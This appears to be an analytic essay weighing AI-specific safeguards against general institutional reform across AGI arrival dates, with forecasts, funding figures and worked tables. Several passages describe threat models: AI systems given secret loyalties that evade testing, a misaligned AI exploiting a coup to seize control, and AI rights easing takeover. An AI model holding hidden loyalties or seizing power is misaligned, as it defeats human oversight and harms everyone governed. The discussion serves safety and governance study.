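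Most people can't divide a career in this way, and how well a job suits them may matter more than the average difference between fields. Even if the average person does five times as much good in institutional work as in alignment research, someone who is average at institutional work but ten times as productive as average at alignment research would do more good in alignment. 80,000 Hours thinks a person might have 100 times the impact in a job that fits them better.

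Good workers may also be scarcer than money. Funders gave AI safety $566 million in 2025, or about $0.5 million for each of the 1,100 people in the field. The total expected in 2026 would be $1.7 million per person if the field were still that size. The field has grown, so the true figure is lower, but funding has probably grown faster.

According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Colleagues might have given out much of that money anyway. If a tenth of it would otherwise have gone unspent, the new grantmaker would have added $3 million in grants.

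Jobs in Flourishing are harder to find. MacAskill and Trammell say that contributing is often difficult at present, and that many people would do better to build skills or savings until there are more openings. They also say many others would do more good in the established parts of existential-risk work.

### Where the effort goes now

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go safely. Its three top problems, which it considers nearly tied, are loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics. Its main AI profile was mostly about misalignment before a revision described in its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). The current list also includes digital minds, space governance and AI tools for better decisions, but not general institutional reform.

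Coefficient Giving puts most of its existential-risk money into AI safety and biosecurity. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. It has also committed over $150 million to biosecurity so far this year, up from $65 million in 2025. But existential risk isn't its only priority, as its $1 billion for GiveWell shows.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, is even more concentrated. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86 per cent of the $34 million it recommended that year went to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. The estimate comes from a Forum user who sorted the grantees by reading their websites.

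Forethought has made the most detailed case for Flourishing. Its 2026 plans, described in Manifund's *Research on how to navigate the transition*, include work on the character of AI systems, AI-enabled coups and space governance, but not campaigns for new constitutions. They also include work on Survival, through deals with AI systems that might make a misaligned takeover less likely.

These organisations agree that AI-specific institutions deserve more attention than general reform, but they did not reach that view independently. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and works at Forethought. Forethought reports that its research was one of the main influences on 80,000 Hours' new ranking. Coefficient has been 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and it recommends Forethought to other donors.

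## What changes if advanced AI arrives within a few years?

The case for preferring AI-specific institutions to general reform depends heavily on how soon AI will transform the world. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario "AI 2027", brought its forecasts sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Three months earlier the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

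The biggest reason for the change was METR's finding that the test scores of Anthropic's models are rising about twice as fast as before. METR's central estimate was 1.9 times, and it guessed that AI now causes about 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November was under 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's model.

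The 1.9 figure is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new forecasts, gives METR's 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that other assumptions about how hard the tests are produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, with the same 80 per cent share, AI would be adding only 8 per cent to the pace.

Other forecasters expect advanced AI later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026), written before METR's report, gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years and a median date of 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. By "transformative" he means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles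 the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated progress, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This counts against the slower forecasts. But in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at only about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent.

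Forecasters' dates also change a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes from this uncertainty that a plan is bad if it needs more time than AI arriving in 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer.

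### How long reforms take

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. It became law in August 2024, with most duties starting later. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, but governments didn't agree on a treaty until 1987, and it took effect in 1989. The Welsh law on future generations took four years to influence the decision it is best known for influencing, and after ten years it hadn't changed the whole public sector.

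Governments can act much faster when they already have the power they need, as the US Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic's models. Creating a new power, or persuading several countries to share one, usually takes years. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, even winning the next US presidential election would come too late, because the winner won't take office until January 2029.

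On Ord's forecast, a project that needs five years to pay off has a one-in-five chance of finishing too late, so it keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. If the chance of advanced AI arriving within five years were 70 per cent, the project would keep only 30 per cent. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the risk of finishing too late.

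Institutions may also have less time for each decision once AI speeds up research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technological progress compressed into ten years. If the Cuban missile crisis had run ten times as fast, it would have lasted about 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

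### Leaving questions until later

Someone who expects AGI in three years has reason to prefer alignment research to constitutional reform, because reform would mostly come too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a stronger argument, for working on alignment alone. It holds that a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make every other plan irrelevant, while people could use an aligned one to solve their remaining problems, with much better information than anyone has now.

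They accept this reasoning for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it much faster, because the early work helps only until the AI arrives. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later. A reformer could likewise argue that many details of how a civilisation spread across galaxies should govern itself can wait.

Early arrival may also make direct work more valuable because AI takeover is more likely and fewer people will have worked on preventing it. But according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the value of the future saved from a takeover may also depend on when AI arrives. One of the note's two authors estimated this value for three dates when AI might fully automate AI research, by multiplying the chances of avoiding four other failures. Each percentage assumes that the world has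 avoided AI takeover and the failures in the rows above it.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect well and bargain successfully | 50% | 55% | 40% |
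| **Chance of avoiding all four failures** | **21%** | **27%** | **16%** |

(The note gives 14 per cent for 2045, but the four estimates multiply to 16.) The other author's totals are much lower, at about 4 per cent for 2027, 7 for 2035 and 4 for 2045, but they also peak in 2035. On the first author's numbers, planning for 2027 instead of 2035 is justified only if a person could remove 29 per cent more takeover risk in the earlier case. On the second author's numbers, the threshold is 54 per cent. The note suggests that experienced researchers who can start today may meet it, but funders may not, since it is hard to spend billions well in a year. Both authors admit that they could easily have produced a different ranking on another day.

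### Who holds power when it arrives

Leaving the other problems to superintelligence works only if the people in charge of it want to follow good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a few people could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country or an AI company. They think this danger probably comes before AI takeover, because AI could take control more easily with help from people who already had power. Once those people controlled the later, more capable AI, nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

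Alignment alone doesn't prevent a coup, since plotters could use an AI that faithfully obeys its owner. They would also have to give their AI a great deal of power and could not easily have other people check it, so a misaligned system might exploit the coup to take control for itself.

In the table, the estimated chance of a coup if the United States becomes dominant is 22 per cent if AI research is automated in 2027, 10 per cent for 2035 and 7 per cent for 2045. If China becomes dominant, the estimated chance of such extreme concentration of power is about 50 per cent at every date. For 2027, the United States is given an 85 per cent chance of dominance and China 10 per cent, so the total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 24 per cent, most of it from the United States. For 2045, the chances of dominance are 35 and 50 per cent, and the total risk is about 27 per cent, nearly all of it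 from China. A safeguard in American law would therefore address most of the risk if AI comes soon but very little if it comes late. These estimates are one person's guesses, and the later totals depend heavily on the figure for China.

Some opportunities to share power will disappear when people learn who has won. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States has an 80 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence first and China 20 per cent. If each country values resources at the square root of its share, so that each extra unit matters less than the last, winning everything is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Without an agreement, the expected value is therefore 0.8 for the United States and 0.2 for China. An 80–20 split would be worth 0.89 and 0.45, so both should agree to it beforehand. After winning, the United States would lose by honouring the agreement, because its value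 would fall from 1 to 0.89. The agreement therefore has to bind the winner, and nobody has shown how to do that.

AI researchers face a similar deadline. They can influence companies by refusing to work for reckless ones, but only while companies need them. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, researchers could lose much of that influence during 2027.

Forethought nevertheless tentatively advises people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover to plan for AI arriving in ten years or more. Its reasons are that humanity is more likely to survive if AI arrives later, and that reformers will understand the problems better by then. This advice sets aside how likely each date is. Even if a project would do twice as much good by planning for AI in 2045, it should plan for 2027 if AI is three times as likely to arrive then. Urgency also matters, because some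 projects, such as a safeguard against a coup in 2027, can't wait.

### Guarding against AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) summarises the three routes to a coup that worried them most. A leader could make AI systems loyal to one person instead of to an institution. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that tests don't reveal. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is extremely good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

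Companies and governments could require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. They could also restrict what even senior executives can do with the most capable models. Armies could buy AI from several companies, and more than one branch of government could oversee its use. Much of this could begin under existing contracts and powers, without a new constitution.

Using several AI suppliers can backfire. If each supplier has an independent 10 per cent chance of hiding a loyalty to the same plotter, an army with one supplier faces a 10 per cent chance that the plot succeeds. With three suppliers, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent if the plotter needs all of them, but rises to 27 per cent if any one is enough. The army would have to design its systems so that no single company's AI could seize control.

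An AI that refuses unlawful orders must decide which orders are unlawful. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what it should do if it is told to follow both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Refusing too readily could paralyse a government during a real attack, but an AI that hardly ever refuses would protect nobody. These safeguards would restrain the same leaders who have to approve them, so reformers may do best to act while no leader expects to benefit from a coup.

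### AI tools for forecasting and negotiation

Better public decisions would help with dangers that nobody has foreseen. An AI forecaster could answer thousands of questions about the near future and build a public record of its accuracy. Officials could then use its forecasts to compare policies. Other tools could check claims during a debate or explain a treaty to a minister as often as necessary. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

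AI could also help governments negotiate without revealing their secrets. Suppose a country will sign a treaty on data centres only if it can build at least eight new ones a year, and its rival would accept up to twelve. Neither wants to reveal its limit, because the other would then hold out for that number. Two AI delegates could compare the limits in private, propose ten and then delete everything else. But a government could give its own delegate a false limit to get a better deal, so talks could still fail.

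Persuasive tools are dangerous too, because people can use them to spread false beliefs as well as correct them. An AI that forecasts the near future well may not be reliable about the distant future, and the same is true of human forecasters. Many leaders choose advisers for their loyalty, so they might choose an AI that flatters them. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse complained that British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best models. A government could fix the rules on procurement and confidentiality within a year or two, and officials need practice with these models before a crisis.

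### Agreements that expire unless renewed

If people have to make big decisions before they understand them, they can at least avoid making those decisions permanent by including reauthorisation clauses. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, which is about how long national constitutions have lasted on average.

Countries can start cooperating quickly under a temporary agreement and settle the permanent terms later. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and these came into force four years after that. Forethought reports that the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

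The right length for an agreement is hard to choose. If technology advances ten times as fast as before, a 20-year agreement will cover 200 years' worth of progress at the old pace. Forethought suggests that a clause could instead take effect after AI systems have done a certain amount of computing, though somebody would have to measure the computing.

Expiry can also remove protection just when people need it. If one country has become far stronger by the renewal date, it may prefer to let a treaty lapse or demand better terms. Keeping the old rules until everyone agrees on new ones would avoid that, but it would let any country that liked the old rules make them permanent.

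### An international AGI project

The organisation that builds superintelligence may end up governing much of the world, even if nobody planned it. Its board would decide whose instructions the AI follows and how to settle unclear cases. If AI did nearly all economically valuable work, the board would also control most of the economy. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes sharing this control through a project modelled on Intelsat, led by the United States with other countries as partners.

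Those partners would need bargaining power. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make chips or equipment that AI developers can't easily replace, so they could ask for seats on the board and access to the results. They could strengthen their position by building more chip factories and data centres at home. If all the computers were in one country, its government could ignore the board.

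Putting all development in one joint project could also give anyone planning a coup a single organisation to seize. Pooling several companies' computing power could quickly roughly triple the amount available for the largest training runs, which would speed up the technology the project was supposed to control. Excluding China might make it race harder, but Forethought considers including it politically infeasible for now. With so little time, designing the rules in advance may be more useful than campaigning for the whole project, because governments sometimes accept in a crisis what they rejected a year earlier.

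### Space and digital minds

Rules on space are more urgent than they may seem. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in 2025 that countries were likely to make major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027. These could last for decades, as the last important treaty has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. A short clause could require international consent for any mission beyond the solar system. Another could limit claims to resources once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's economy.

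The clause's main weakness is that it would be hard to enforce. Sending 10 billion one-kilogram probes to other galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the sun gives off in a minute. A country that already controlled industry in space could launch them before anyone stopped it. The clause would help mainly by giving other countries clear grounds to intervene early.

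Societies need rules for digital minds soon because companies may create huge numbers of them before anyone knows which are conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest considering rights to own property, make contracts and permanently leave bad conditions. Under the last of these, nobody could reload a copy that had asked not to return. Such rights could also give an AI with its own goals a peaceful way to pursue them, and so less reason to seize power.

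Giving AIs the wrong rights could make an AI takeover easier. If every copy of an AI had a vote, a system that started with 1,000 copies and doubled each day would outnumber all living people in 23 days. Strong AI welfare rules might also forbid some methods that researchers use to align or control AI. Lawmakers can't rely on asking AIs how they feel, because companies can train them to give particular answers. For now, research and temporary minimum standards seem safer than settling AI rights permanently.

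### Arrival in 3, 10 or 30 years

Comparing two projects that cost the same shows how much the arrival date matters. The first is a rule that military AI must refuse unlawful orders and keep records that several public bodies can inspect. It takes effect after one year and would be worth 10 units if powerful AI arrived then. Its value halves for each additional five years before powerful AI arrives, because the technology changes and other people would probably have written a similar rule anyway.

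The other project is a general reform that helps courts and legislatures restrain governments. It can't take effect in the first four years. After that, the chance that it is in effect rises by 5 percentage points a year, up to 80 per cent. It is worth 6 units if it is in effect when AI arrives. All these numbers are invented.

| AI arrives in | Value of the AI-specific rule | Value of the general reform |
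|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.6 | 0 |
| 10 years | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 30 years | 0.2 | 4.8 |

The general reform ranks higher only if AI takes more than about eleven and a half years to arrive. If the reform were worth 30 units instead of 6, that threshold would fall to about seven years, but the reform would still be worth nothing if AI arrived in three.

A donor who is unsure when advanced AI will arrive can average the rows, weighting each by its probability. Probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, from the soonest date to the latest, give an expected value of 5.4 for the rule and 1.0 for the reform. Probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 per cent, which are closer to Ord's view, give 2.7 and 2.6. On these numbers, slow reform is competitive only for people who expect advanced AI much later than the AI Futures Project does.

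One reader of Ord's essay argued that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, but that work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. If so, the rule's value would fade more slowly. If that value halved every 20 years instead of every five, the general reform would overtake the rule only after about 22 years.

The bottom row also assumes that the donor must choose today. If advanced AI were 30 years away, she could save her money and pay for an up-to-date rule shortly before AI arrived, whereas the general reform would have to start many years earlier. But she may get very little notice. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August that their forecasts had barely changed, and less than three months later they expected a superhuman AI researcher within about a year.
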